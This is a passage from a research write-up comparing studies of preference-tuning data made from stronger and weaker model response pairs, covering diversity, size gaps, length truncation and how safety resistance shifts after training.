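The test with more generators does not clearly show that diversity helps. The seven-generator group contains models from the single-pair experiments, so it comes closest to changing diversity alone, and it improved on the single-pair average by only about 0.2 points. The nine-generator group did better, but it added new models, which were ranked by their scores on three benchmarks, including IFEval. Much of the gain was on IFEval, where some of the rejected models were extremely weak. A wider gap in instruction following could therefore explain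 the gain just as well as greater diversity.

Widening the gap within a single pair helped a little. When Curci and colleagues replaced OLMo 2 7B with OLMo 2 32B as the preferred model and kept the 1-billion-parameter model as the rejected one, all five targets improved, by about 0.5 points on average. With Qwen3, moving from 4 to 32 billion parameters helped four of the five. None of these changes came close to matching the original data for the targets that had gained most from it.

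Curci and colleagues' results conflict with Geng and colleagues' success on OLMo-2-7B-SFT. The two studies used different targets and pairs, and Curci and colleagues didn't test the Qwen2.5 pair that had worked best. They also discarded responses that reached the length limit, which may matter. In Geng and colleagues' data, the rejected responses were longer on average, probably because small models sometimes repeated themselves until they hit the limit. Discarding such responses removes some of the clearest differences in quality and makes the preferred response more often the longer one.

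The stronger model in a pair can also be worse at something people care about. Qwen2.5-3B resisted 57.6% of attempts to trick it into unsafe answers, while Qwen2.5-1.5B resisted 71.1%. After Geng and colleagues trained Tülu's SFT model to prefer the larger model's responses, the SFT model's resistance fell from 90.1% to 74.7%. They suspect that it learned this difference too. That can't be the only cause, because resistance also fell to 82.0% with the Llama pair, whose larger model was more resistant than the smaller one, and to 79.1% with the original Tülu 3 data.

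One way to avoid unwanted differences is to stop using two models. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues pair a response with a revised version of it, so the two share much of their wording and style. *Learning from One Another* (ICML workshop, 2026) takes both responses from a single model and introduces a specific local error into the rejected one. In both methods, the developer chooses how the responses should differ, so someone has to know in advance what would make a response better or worse.
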